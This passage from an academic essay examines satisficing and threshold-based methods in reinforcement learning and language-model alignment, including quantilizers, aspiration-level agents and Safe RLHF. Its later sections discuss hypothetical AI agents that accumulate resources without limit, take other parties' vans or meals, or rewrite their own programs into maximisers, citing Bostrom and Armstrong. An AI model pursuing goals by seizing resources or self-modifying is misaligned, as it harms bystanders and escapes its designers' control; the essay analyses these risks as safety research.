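A constraint requires the designer to specify a level that the system can reach. A *thresholded lexicographic order*, which works much like ConSat, also handles levels the system can't reach. It compares policies by min(J_duty, τ), where τ is the level that counts as enough, and uses J_goal only to break ties. This fits the view of sufficientarians who give strict priority to providing enough. Skalse and Abate showed that a Markov reward can't reproduce such an ordering except in special cases, so a designer needs a different algorithm.

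Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed one in 1998. As Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the system keeps a separate set of Q-learning estimates for each objective and caps the duty estimates at τ. With one duty and one goal, it proceeds as follows:

1. In the current state, keep only the actions with the highest capped duty estimate. Every action that reaches τ ties for the highest.
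2. From those, take the action with the best estimate for the goal.
3. Observe the two rewards and the next state.
4. Update both sets of estimates, looking ahead only to actions that would survive the same selection in the next state, and cap the new duty estimate at τ.

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) calls τ a *local* threshold. The system applies the same threshold to its estimates in every state, which causes most of the problems.

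Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate one failure in a small maze. The system's duty is to reach an exit, where it receives its only duty reward, and its goal is to avoid bad tiles on the way. Suppose the exit reward and τ are both 1. With γ at 0.9, an action two steps from the exit has a duty value of 0.9 at best, and earlier actions have less. None of these values reaches τ, so the system always takes the shortest route and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action has a duty value of 1 because the system could still reach the exit afterwards, so it has no reason to go there. People can similarly put off a duty without a deadline, because on any given day they can still do it tomorrow.

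One alternative, which Li and Czarnecki use, is to accept any action whose estimate is within some margin of the best available. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, "I need to get there in 30 minutes" sets a fixed level, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" sets a margin. Changing the algorithm this way also changes the ethical standard, from what philosophers call an absolute standard to a comparative one. Tercan and Prabhu report that this change doesn't solve the maze either.

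Random outcomes create a further problem. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) describes a spaceship that must deliver a shipment to another planet and return with the payment. On each leg, it can take a slow, safe indirect route, a direct route with a 90 per cent chance of success, or an instant teleporter with an 85 per cent chance. The standard requires at least an 88 per cent chance of completing the whole mission and, subject to that, the shortest possible travel time. The table shows five of the ship's nine policies.

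| Outward leg | Return leg | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.61 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |

The best policy that meets the standard is to go out directly and return indirectly, which takes 14.5 units of time, but the algorithm doesn't find it. Once the ship has reached the other planet, the direct route home has a 90 per cent chance of success. That exceeds the 88 per cent threshold, and the direct route is faster, so the algorithm chooses it. The whole mission then stays above the threshold only if the ship takes the indirect route out. The resulting policy takes 19.9 units of time and is no safer than the best one.

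Giving the system a memory of its past rewards doesn't help, because the ship earns nothing for success until it gets home. When the ship reaches the other planet, the record of rewards is the same whichever route it took. To choose well there, the system would have to account for the missions that failed on the way out, which never reach that planet.

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tested the example. The algorithm ended with the best policy in only one of 20 training runs. When they gradually reduced the size of the updates so that the estimates settled, the algorithm ended with the slower policy in all 20. Noise in the estimates had caused the single success. Noise matters more with a threshold than in ordinary Q-learning, because an error that moves an estimate from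 0.87 to 0.89 changes an action from unacceptable to acceptable.

They also tried several repairs. Giving −1 for a failed mission lets the system keep a record of the risk it took on the way out, and with settled estimates it found the best policy every time. But it never found that policy when they added a stop on the direct route, which delayed the penalty by a step. Another version kept statistics on the episodes in which the ship didn't reach the current state. It succeeded in 15 of 20 runs, and in the other five it chose policies with an 85 per cent chance of success, which is below the threshold.

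A random mixture does better than any single policy that meets the standard. Vamplew and colleagues calculate that if the ship teleports out and returns indirectly in 65 per cent of missions, and takes the indirect route both ways in the rest, it succeeds 90.25 per cent of the time and takes 13.225 units on average. As with the coin-tossing donor, some customers then get service below the standard. Vamplew and colleagues accept that consistent outcomes may be preferable.

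Tercan and Prabhu adjust the whole policy instead of choosing actions state by state. Their algorithm finds the most important objective still below its threshold and works out which small change to the policy would improve it fastest. It then alters that change so that it shouldn't reduce any higher-priority objective, and repeats. In one maze, seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. In the maze where the duty is to reach an exit, four of ten did. This improves on an algorithm that can't solve these mazes at all, but few people would rely on it for a serious duty.

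### Weights large enough to guarantee priority

A designer who wants duty to come first can also go back to penalties and make them large enough. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, show how large they have to be. They use three rewards: R₀ for the system's own task, R_N for norms, which is negative when the system violates one, and R_E for praiseworthy acts, which is never negative. They call a policy *ethical* if no other policy does better on norms or on praise, and *ethical-optimal* if it also does best at the task among the ethical policies. The system maximises

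R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

Their theorem states that if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite weight w makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. The proof uses the fact that, for any unethical policy, raising w far enough makes an ethical policy score higher. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so a weight above the largest one needed for any of them is enough for all of them.

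To find the weight w, the algorithm first computes the policies that are best for at least one positive w. It then selects those with the highest ethical return and looks for a w at which they beat all the others from every state. Suppose a delivery robot can save time by cutting through private gardens, which violates a norm.

| Policy | Meals | Return on norms | Total with w = 4 | Total with w = 6 |
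|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts through two gardens | 20 | −2 | 12 | 8 |
| Cuts through one garden | 17 | −1 | 13 | 11 |
| Stays on the road | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Staying on the road beats two gardens once w exceeds 4 and beats one garden once w exceeds 5, so any weight above 5 keeps the robot on the road. This doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's result, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues need only the best policies to be right, not the ranking of the rest. In effect, they move the release point beyond anything the robot could gain in this environment. If the robot moves to a town where a garden saves ten meals, a weight of 6 no longer protects the gardens.

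The guarantee also holds only if one policy is best for both norms and praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare this condition to the principle that "ought implies can", but it is stronger. If the robot would earn praise for taking a lost child home, and a norm forbids it to leave its route, no policy is best for both and the theorem doesn't apply. The designer must also know the environment well enough to compute the policies. Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) say that a version for several agents works only on small problems, and they use deep learning to extend it.

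The resulting standard is very demanding. A system is ethical in this sense only if it behaves as praiseworthily as possible, which leaves no room for supererogation. Where chance is involved, it will also give up a meal to remove a one-in-a-million risk of breaking a norm, which requires a weight of more than a million. The designer can make the standard less demanding by changing R_E. If she gives praise only for the first person the robot aids, and records whether it has aided anyone, then aiding one person earns as much praise as aiding two, so aiding one is enough to meet the standard.

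The thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* gives duty priority by having the agent work out what it must do before the reward has any influence. In its example, a simulated delivery agent must cross a narrow bridge. Under one rule, the agent must attempt a rescue if someone is in the water. Under another, it must not push anyone off the bridge. The agent ranks the rules in case they conflict. When it overlooks a reason, a "moral judge" corrects it, and the agent adds a rule or changes the ranking. A *shield* can enforce a prohibition by blocking the forbidden actions, while a separately trained network carries out rescues. When no duty applies, the agent maximises its delivery reward.

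This is close to Nozick's side-constraints, since small benefits can't add up to justify a blocked action. A designer could lift the block when the harm at stake passes T by adding a higher-ranked rule that applies only then. Risk is harder to include, because a rule triggered by a person on the bridge treats a 1 per cent chance of a collision the same as a near certainty. The thesis discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a difficulty. Singh and colleagues complain that shielding leaves the safety in the machinery and not in the agent. That matters if the designer wants the system to act for the right reasons, but much less if she only wants it to act permissibly.

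### Thresholds for language models

Engineers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which one model learns to predict people's ratings of replies and its predictions serve as the reward. A single rating mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. Dai and colleagues separated the two in Safe RLHF (2023). They asked people to judge each quality separately, trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and used the Lagrangian method to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit.

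Chehade and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, apply a threshold without retraining the model. They call their method satisficing alignment and cite Simon. A language model writes a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their method changes the probabilities of the next token. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the helpfulness and harmlessness scores that a finished reply can be expected to get, the new probabilities should

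maximise E[Q₁] − β × (distance from the original model) subject to E[Q₂] ≥ c

For each token, the method does the following:

1. Sample ten candidates from the original model.
2. Estimate Q₁ and Q₂ for each candidate by letting a model complete the reply and scoring the result.
3. Estimate the weight λ that would satisfy the constraint, using a formula that avoids a lengthy search.
4. Multiply each candidate's original probability by exp[(Q₁ + λQ₂) ÷ β], rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and draw the next token.

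The distance term removes the tie between policies A and B in the robot example. It penalises moving too far towards either policy, so a single weight can pick out a mixture. If the original model chose each policy half the time, a weight of 0.6 would leave the mix at 50:50, which scores exactly (7, 5). If the original model chose A nine times in ten, and β were 1, a weight of about 0.82 would produce the same mix.

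To choose the threshold c, Chehade and colleagues sorted replies by a harmlessness score that ran from −36 to 0 and asked GPT-4 which replies were harmless. It approved more than 90 per cent of those that scored −12 or higher, so they set c at −12. They then compared their method with one that maximises a weighted combination of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. GPT-4 judged both methods' replies against those of a baseline model. Their method's rate of wins or ties on helpfulness was 22.3 per cent better than the other method's, but the other method did better on harmlessness. One would expect this if harmlessness above the threshold has no further value. However, the threshold was fairly low, as it corresponded to replies that matched or beat the baseline's harmlessness only half the time.

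The constraint also applies to an expected score. If half of the model's replies score −2 and half score −22, the average is −12, which meets the limit even though half of the replies fall well below it. The estimates of λ and the two scores are approximate too. Chehade and colleagues prove bounds on how far their method falls short of the best combined Lagrangian score, but these bounds don't limit how badly a particular reply can violate the threshold.

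Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, simplify the procedure by estimating one weight in advance on a small set of examples. They multiply the harm score by that weight, subtract it from the reward, and use the result in existing methods. They report that the most successful of these, *best-of-N*, came close to methods that retrain the model. In best-of-N, the model writes N replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Once the weight is fixed, however, the harm term is an ordinary finite penalty. A reply to a dangerous request can still get the highest score if it is helpful enough, and the score doesn't reflect whether the system has already used up its allowance of harm on other requests.

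Chehade and colleagues' use of "satisficing" also differs from Simon's and Slote's, because their method requires only enough harmlessness in order to increase helpfulness, which has no threshold. A designer who thought a reply could be helpful enough would have to cap the helpfulness score too. The method would then rank a reply that just reached the cap equally with a much better one, except for how close each was to what the original model would have written.

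## Methods that do not maximise: quantilizers, aspiration levels and satisficing search

A designer can change how the system chooses instead of changing the reward. The system might pick at random from the better options, aim for a target, or stop searching once it finds an option that is good enough. People often call these rules satisficing, but some set no threshold for what is good enough, and others still maximise something.

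### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger she had in mind with a maximiser whose goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a human worker, would choose each action. It then takes three steps:

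1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the best ones, up to a fraction q of the base distribution's total probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution.

Suppose a delivery robot's base distribution records how often volunteers have followed each of four plans. One of these plans, followed one time in a thousand, is to take meals from another shelter, and the robot's utility function counts those meals as delivered.

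| Plan | Meals | Volunteers | Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short round | 12 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usual round | 20 | 30% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Long round | 24 | 9.9% | 24.75% | 99% | 0% |
| Take another shelter's meals | 40 | 0.1% | 0.25% | 1% | 100% |

With q at 0.1, the robot takes the other shelter's meals one time in a hundred, which is ten times as often as the volunteers do. No plan can become more than ten times as likely, because the robot is choosing from a tenth of the distribution. If p(a) is the base probability of action a and P(a) is the quantilizer's, then P(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm the action does, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

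Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a)

If taking the meals does 2 units of harm and the other plans do none, the expected harm is 0.002 for the volunteers, 0.02 for the robot and 2 for a maximiser. The designer doesn't have to know which plan is harmful, as long as she trusts the volunteers on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

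### A rank instead of a level

MIRI calls quantilizing a formalisation of satisficing, which it describes as choosing actions that achieve some minimum of expected utility. But a quantilizer sets its cut-off by rank. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the cut-off as the lowest utility level that the base distribution exceeds with probability at most q, so it depends on what the volunteers usually achieve, not on what the shelter needs.

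If the shelter needs 18 meals, the usual round delivers enough, but a robot with q set to 0.1 never chooses it. In a hard winter, perhaps only one volunteer plan in twenty reaches 18 meals. Half of the plans in the top tenth then fall short, so half of the robot's choices leave the shelter without enough.

A designer can make the rank coincide with the level by setting q to the base probability of reaching that level. In the table, 40 per cent of the volunteers' plans deliver at least 18 meals, so a quantilizer with q at 0.4 chooses among exactly those. This is equivalent to drawing plans from the base distribution one at a time and taking the first that delivers at least 18, which is Simon's procedure with the options in random order. Expected harm is then at most 2.5 times the volunteers'. To keep the level at 18 in the hard winter, she would have to lower q to 0.05, which would raise the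 limit on harm to 20 times the volunteers'. Fixing q instead would keep that limit constant but let the level vary.

Gabriel describes a quantilizer as potentially indifferent within a top tier of good outcomes. This is accurate in one respect, because the robot would be no more likely to take the other shelter's meals if there were 4,000 of them instead of 40. But its utility function still ranks taking them first, and the robot doesn't treat the plans in the tier alike, since it chooses the long round 99 times as often.

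That unequal treatment is useful. If the designer had capped the reward at 18 meals and let the robot maximise, the usual round, the long round and the theft would tie, and the robot might take the other shelter's meals every night. A quantilizer breaks such ties by following the base distribution.

A quantilizer still maximises expected utility, subject to a limit on how far it may depart from the base distribution. MIRI reports Taylor's result that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. To guarantee the limit for every possible pattern of harm, a strategy can't give any action a probability above p(a)/q, because all the harm might come from that one action. Under that cap, the strategy with the highest expected utility gives the best action the highest probability allowed, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.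 That strategy is a quantilizer, and it picks from the top of the ranking whether or not something lower would have been enough.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly is unlikely to improve safety enough to justify the lost performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead the agent plans. Someone who believes in a threshold needn't regret lost performance above it. The objection is a good one below the threshold, since in the hard winter a quantilizer with q at 0.1 makes the robot less likely to choose its best plans when the shelter most needs them.

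### Trusting the base distribution

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. Records of human behaviour are the obvious source, but they need some variety. If a model predicts almost exactly what a given volunteer will do tonight, the distribution contains little besides that one plan, so the quantilizer has little to select from. The quantilizer also can't find a good plan that no volunteer would ever try.

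MIRI mentions a further difficulty when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose the side effects of half the volunteers' plans do 1,000 units of good and those of the other half do 1,000 units of harm, so they cancel out on average. The guarantee ignores the good and limits expected harm to ten times its average of 500 units. That limit is 5,000 units, which is more than the worst plan could do. A quantilizer that selects for meals might then keep mostly harmful plans and lose the benefits that had offset the harm.

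Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. Suppose one guest lives so far away that the robot can deliver more meals overall by skipping him. Volunteers skip him on one evening in a hundred. Those plans rank at the top, so a quantilizer with q at 0.1 skips him on one evening in ten. If going without for three evenings running would put him in hospital, the volunteers' chance of causing this is one in a million and the robot's is one in a thousand. The robot can make this harm up to 1,000 times likelier, rather than ten, because it applies the limit of ten afresh each evening. For harms that add up from one evening to the next, the limit is still ten. The designer can restore the original limit by having the robot quantilize over whole three-evening schedules, but it then selects less strongly on each evening and delivers fewer meals.

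It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer. A reply in Forethought's newsletter calls training quantilizers an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) includes a quantilising reinforcement learner, but the designer has to supply its threshold, and the paper leaves open when an agent could adjust the threshold itself.

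The best-of-N method for language models approximates a quantilizer when q isn't too small. A reply can win only if at least one of the N draws produces it, so no reply becomes more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q at 0.1. Approximating a quantilizer with q at one in a million would take about a million draws for every choice.

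### Aiming at a target

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project on agents that don't maximise. According to PIK's *The SatisfIA project*, its agents fulfil goals that people state as constraints, which the project calls *aspirations*. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm for such agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The designer chooses one or more quantities to measure and says what their expected totals should be, without having to think that more of any of them is always better.

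If an agent has a target of 70 and can choose between an act worth 40 and an act worth 100, it can choose each half the time. The average is then 70, as the designer asked, but no single outcome is worth 70, and half the outcomes are worth 40. Always choosing the act worth 100 would also miss the target, by exceeding it.

Over several steps, the agent passes its target forward. For a single quantity and an exact target, the method works like this:

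1. Before starting, work out the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent can achieve from each state, and after each action in that state.
2. In the current state, pick any action. If the target lies within that action's range, keep it.
3. If it doesn't, give the action the nearest target it can meet, and pick another action that can miss in the opposite direction. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back to the original target.
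4. Take the chosen action and observe the next state. If the action's target was three quarters of the way up its range, set the new target three quarters of the way up the next state's range, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the shelter's robot has three evenings to deliver 18 meals and starts with a full battery. It delivers 10 on the first evening, which leaves a target of 8 and a low battery. It can deliver 4 meals on each remaining evening and reach exactly 18. Or it can recharge on the second evening and then deliver either 10 meals or none on the third. To average 8, it must go out on the third evening with probability 0.8. The shelter then gets 20 meals in total with probability 0.8 and only 10 otherwise. Both plans average 18 meals, so the algorithm allows either. Changing the target to an average of at least 18 would still allow the gamble.

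Dima and colleagues see the freedom to pick any action in step 2 as an advantage, since the agent can use it to be careful. It might prefer actions that lead to less variable totals, which would favour going out twice. It might also stay close to a default policy, or avoid states from which a malfunction could make the environment very unpredictable. They advise against simply minimising any of these measures, because strongly optimising a safety measure can have unintended consequences too. They suggest that the agent instead choose at random, with a higher probability for actions that score better.

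### Targets for several goods

When there are several quantities, the designer specifies a set of acceptable combinations. One of Dima and colleagues' examples is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro apiece. The designer does not have to say how many oranges an apple is worth. The algorithm looks for one more policy than there are quantities. With two quantities, it looks for three policies whose average results form a triangle around an acceptable combination, and the agent steers by mixing actions that lead towards different corners.

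If each quantity is the number of meals one guest gets, the designer can set a minimum for every guest, which no weighted sum of their meals could do. But these minimums again apply to averages.

The set of acceptable combinations also has to be *convex*, which means that if two results are acceptable, every average of the two is too. This is a problem for a duty to aid one of two people. Aiding only the first and aiding only the second are both acceptable, so the average, half an act of aid for each, must also be acceptable. An agent can achieve that average by aiding both people half the time and neither the other half.

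The designer can deal with some of these problems by setting limits on the probabilities of events. She can require at least a 95 per cent chance that the shelter gets 18 meals, and at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury. No reward can match such limits exactly, but an aspiration can, because any policy within them fulfils it.

Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets every achievable target, provided that the agent has a correct model of its environment and can never return to an earlier state. Their experiments are much more modest, and count how many rounds the algorithm took to find suitable policies in randomly generated environments with two actions in each state. The number of rounds seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities. They also mention preliminary results, for a single quantity, which suggest that an agent could learn the necessary policies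 by reinforcement learning. These tests concern whether the method is practical to compute, and don't measure whether such agents do less harm than maximisers in a realistic task.

Aspirations are a real alternative to maximising the good. As with the robot that had to help exactly 60 per cent of the time, no reward makes an equal mix of the acts worth 40 and 100 the only optimal policy. The agent must still know the highest total it could reach, because it sets its targets by their position between the lowest and highest totals. It therefore does the searching and comparing that Pettit thought a satisficer should avoid.

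The agent can also drift away from a satisficing standard. Dima and colleagues point out that an agent whose goal is a total of *at least* some level starts out as a kind of satisficer, since the highest total is acceptable. But the algorithm may shrink the set of acceptable totals from step to step until it excludes the highest ones. People who fear extreme results may welcome this, but someone who thinks that 18 meals are enough and 25 are better has no reason to want the robot to rule out 25.

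### Stopping the search

Pettit's thesis A holds that satisficing can be worthwhile because it saves effort, and researchers who study learning have worked out how much it can save. In a *bandit problem*, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it doesn't know, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each time, it chooses between trying something new and staying with what has worked so far. Its *regret* for a choice is the best option's average reward minus that of the option it chose, and a good algorithm keeps the total regret low.

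Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, measure regret from a threshold M instead. If m is the average reward of the chosen option, the regret is

max(M − m, 0)

Suppose three delivery routes average 16, 19 and 21 meals and the threshold is 18. The ordinary regrets are 5, 2 and 0, while the satisficing regrets are 2, 0 and 0. An agent that minimises satisficing regret is therefore maximising min(m, 18), where m is a route's average.

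The threshold alone does not end the search. Results vary from night to night, so no finite number of trips can make the robot certain that a route averages 18. If it must be certain, it has to keep checking the other routes for ever, and its total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices it makes, as it does for an agent that wants the best route. The search can end only if the robot may settle for a route once it is confident enough that the route is satisfactory. Reverdy and colleagues show that total regret can then stay below a fixed limit, however long the robot works.

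The number of trials needed depends mainly on how close the options are to the threshold. The bound on this number grows with log(1/δ) ÷ ε², where δ is the chance of error the agent tolerates and ε is the gap between an option's average and the threshold. Halving the gap makes the search about four times as long, whereas cutting the tolerated chance of error from 5 to 1 per cent lengthens it by only about half. A designer can therefore require high confidence and still keep most of the saving in trials.

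Their definition also allows for honest mistakes, because an agent that is confident enough incurs no regret even if the route is unsatisfactory. This fits a standard of reasonable conduct better than Slote's view does, since on his view an act is right only if its results are actually good enough.

Reverdy and colleagues also consider a threshold for each individual result. In their example, an animal needs a certain amount of food each day. If it makes many small foraging decisions in a day, it can get by on a good average, but if it makes only one, that one has to go well. Similarly, suppose a shelter needs 18 meals every evening and must choose between two routes. The first averages 20 meals with a standard deviation of 4, and the second averages 19 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the results are normally distributed, the first delivers at least 18 meals on about 69 per cent of evenings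 and the second on about 98 per cent, so the shelter should prefer the second despite its lower average.

### How high to set the level

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) gives an example in which looking for the best option is a serious mistake. An agent faces an enormous number of options, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A popular method called *Thompson sampling* chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. Because there is nearly always a better option among those it hasn't tried, the agent keeps trying new ones, earns an average of about 0.5, and rarely uses what it has learned.

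The satisficing version of Thompson sampling settles on the first option worth at least 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1, this takes ten tries on average, whether there are a thousand options or a million. As the number of options grows without limit, the expected discounted regret is 1 ÷ [2(1 − α)] for Thompson sampling and at most 1 ÷ √(1 − α) for the satisficing version, where α is the discount factor. With α at 0.99, Thompson sampling has a regret of 50 and the satisficing version at most 10. With α at 0.9999, the figures are 5,000 and at most 100.

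A rough calculation gives the lower figure. The search takes about 1/ε tries, each of which loses about half a unit compared with the best option. After that, the agent loses ε/2 on average at every step, which adds up to ε/(2(1 − α)). Lowering the level shortens the search but increases the later loss, and the total is smallest when ε = √(1 − α). An agent with α = 0.99 should therefore accept anything above 0.9, while a more patient one with α = 0.9999 should accept only options above 0.99.

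The same reasoning gave Hannah her lowest acceptable price, except that here the acceptable level rises when the agent has longer to enjoy what it finds. Russo and Van Roy's agent satisfices in Simon's sense, but it does so to collect as much discounted reward as possible, taking into account the reward it loses on poor early tries. They do define a "satisficing regret", which compares the agent with an option that is worse than the best by D. But this differs from ordinary regret by D ÷ (1 − α), which is the same for every policy, so policies rank in the same order on both measures.

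Reverdy and colleagues' threshold can express Slote's view more closely, because the designer can set M at the level that morality requires and leave it there even when searching takes less effort. An agent that knew of routes averaging 19 and 21 would then have no reason to prefer the better one. Engineers usually have Pettit's reason for stopping early. Reverdy and colleagues mention robots that adapt to damage, such as a broken actuator, by trying out new ways of moving. To speed up the search, the designers had the robots look only for a way of moving that performed above a set level.

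Searching can also harm other people. A delivery robot that tries ten routes to find a good one may leave guests hungry on several evenings, and under both measures of regret, good evenings later can outweigh those losses. A designer who thinks that every guest should have enough to eat every evening has to limit which routes the robot tries, perhaps to those that volunteers have already used safely.

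## Whether trained systems come to treat enough as enough

Suppose the shelter's robot earns 1 point on any evening when it delivers at least 18 meals and 0 on any other. After long training, it reaches 18 every evening. It may have learned to stop at the eighteenth meal, to do all it can to make sure it reaches 18, or to deliver everything in the kitchen. All three habits earn the same reward as long as the robot never falls short, so the designer can't tell from the score which one it learned.

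Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the function that training rewards a system for optimising from any function that the system learns to optimise. He notes that not everyone expects trained systems to learn to optimise a function. A threshold in the reward could therefore fail because the system goes to extremes to secure the reward, or because it learns to pursue something that has no threshold.

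### Making sure of enough

Because the robot's reward is pass-or-fail, its expected reward on any evening is its chance of delivering 18 meals. Suppose one van can carry all the meals, but each van has a one in ten chance of breaking down, independently of the others.

| Vans sent | Chance of 18 meals | Gain from the last van |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
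| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If vans are free, a robot that maximises this reward will always send one more.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an extreme version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, describes an agent built solely to produce ten paperclips. Even when it seems to have finished, it always gains more by becoming more certain of the count than by stopping. Bostrom uses the term *infrastructure profusion* for the danger that an agent will harm us by turning most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal.

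The argument assumes that the agent cares only about maximising its chance of success, that more resources always make success a little more certain, and that the agent has enough time to benefit from them. According to the reading-group summary, short time horizons make investment in infrastructure less worthwhile. If the meals must arrive by eight o'clock, recounting them at nine can't change the result, and the robot can build only so much before eight. But a robot that maximises its reward over several years has a reason to build a garage full of spare vans, because they would help on every later evening too. The designer could train the robot to care only about the current evening, but then it would have no reason to recharge its battery for the next.

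A more promising reply is that effort has a cost. If the designer charges 0.001 points per van, the third van is worth sending and the fourth isn't. If she charges 0.0001, the robot stops at four. Extra effort may buy certainty more slowly than this. Suppose that r units of effort leave a 1/r chance of failure and that each unit costs c. The robot then maximises

1 − 1/r − cr

which is largest when r = 1/√c. At a cost of one ten-thousandth of a point, it uses 100 units, and at a cost of one millionth, it uses 1,000. Whatever the relation between effort and certainty, it will never use more than 1/c units, because success is worth only one point. A fixed cost per unit therefore does give a stopping point, although a low cost may put it very far away.

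The robot also counts only the costs its designer included. If it can borrow the hospital's vans without a charge, it has the same incentive as before to take them all. Effort costs are a good answer to the claim that any maximiser with a threshold must spend without limit, but they don't show that it will stop before it harms someone.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests letting the agent stop once it is, say, 89 to 95 per cent certain, and limiting its energy, its computing time and the area it may affect. The commenter adds that Bostrom considers very similar proposals and still finds the problem extremely difficult. A constraint or an aspiration can at least express the standard of stopping at 95 per cent, though an ordinary reward can't match it exactly.

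### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Stuart Armstrong discusses an agent that stops short of certainty in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post on LessWrong. It wants an expected total of nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. Armstrong thinks such an agent has a lot to recommend it. But if it can rewrite its own program, it has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. If U is the number of paperclips, then

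E(U if the agent is a maximiser) ≥ E(U if the agent is a satisficer)

because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. When the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting itself is the easier way to succeed. Armstrong concludes that, unless programmers find a very reliable way to forbid this, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

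The inequality assumes that the two agents are otherwise alike and that nobody penalises maximisers. Armstrong mentions such penalties as an exception, and they may be common. Another commenter suggests that a satisficer might prefer modest demands to taking over the world, because a takeover attempt would provoke opposition and might fail.

Even when the inequality holds, it shows only that becoming a maximiser is one way to get enough. If the agent would also get enough by staying as it is, its standard gives it no reason to change. Armstrong replies that staying a satisficer might not be enough, and the commenter BruceyB gives an example.

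Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips. She is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, or 10 if she refuses the 9. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough. Her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

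Sally could also reach her target by committing in advance to refuse the first prize. Armstrong takes this to mean that a satisficer who chooses whole plans would often behave like a maximiser. But Sally has to follow the maximising plan only because her target is the highest total that any plan offers. With a target of 8.5, she could accept the first prize and remain as she was. A commenter similarly points out that satisficers who choose whole plans can still use their original tie-breaking rule whenever several plans reach the target. The pressure to maximise therefore depends on how close the target is to the best attainable result.

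It also depends on where the designer puts the threshold. Armstrong's agent compares the average number of paperclips with nine, so it would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages ten. If the designer instead caps each possible result at nine before averaging, that gamble is worth almost nothing. Subramani and colleagues' inner and outer versions of an objective differ in the same way. With the cap, Sally expects 8.5 whether she accepts the first prize or holds out, so she has no reason to rewrite herself.

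When a commenter proposed moving the threshold inside the utility function in roughly this way, Armstrong replied, correctly, that the resulting agent was already a maximiser. With a cap on each result, it would again try to make success ever more certain. A threshold on the average avoids this but doesn't determine which option the agent will choose when several are good enough. One commenter warns that an easy way to get enough paperclips may be to build a machine that gathers resources without limit, which could continue after the satisficer's threshold was met. A quantilizer would seldom build such a machine, because the people it imitates seldom do.

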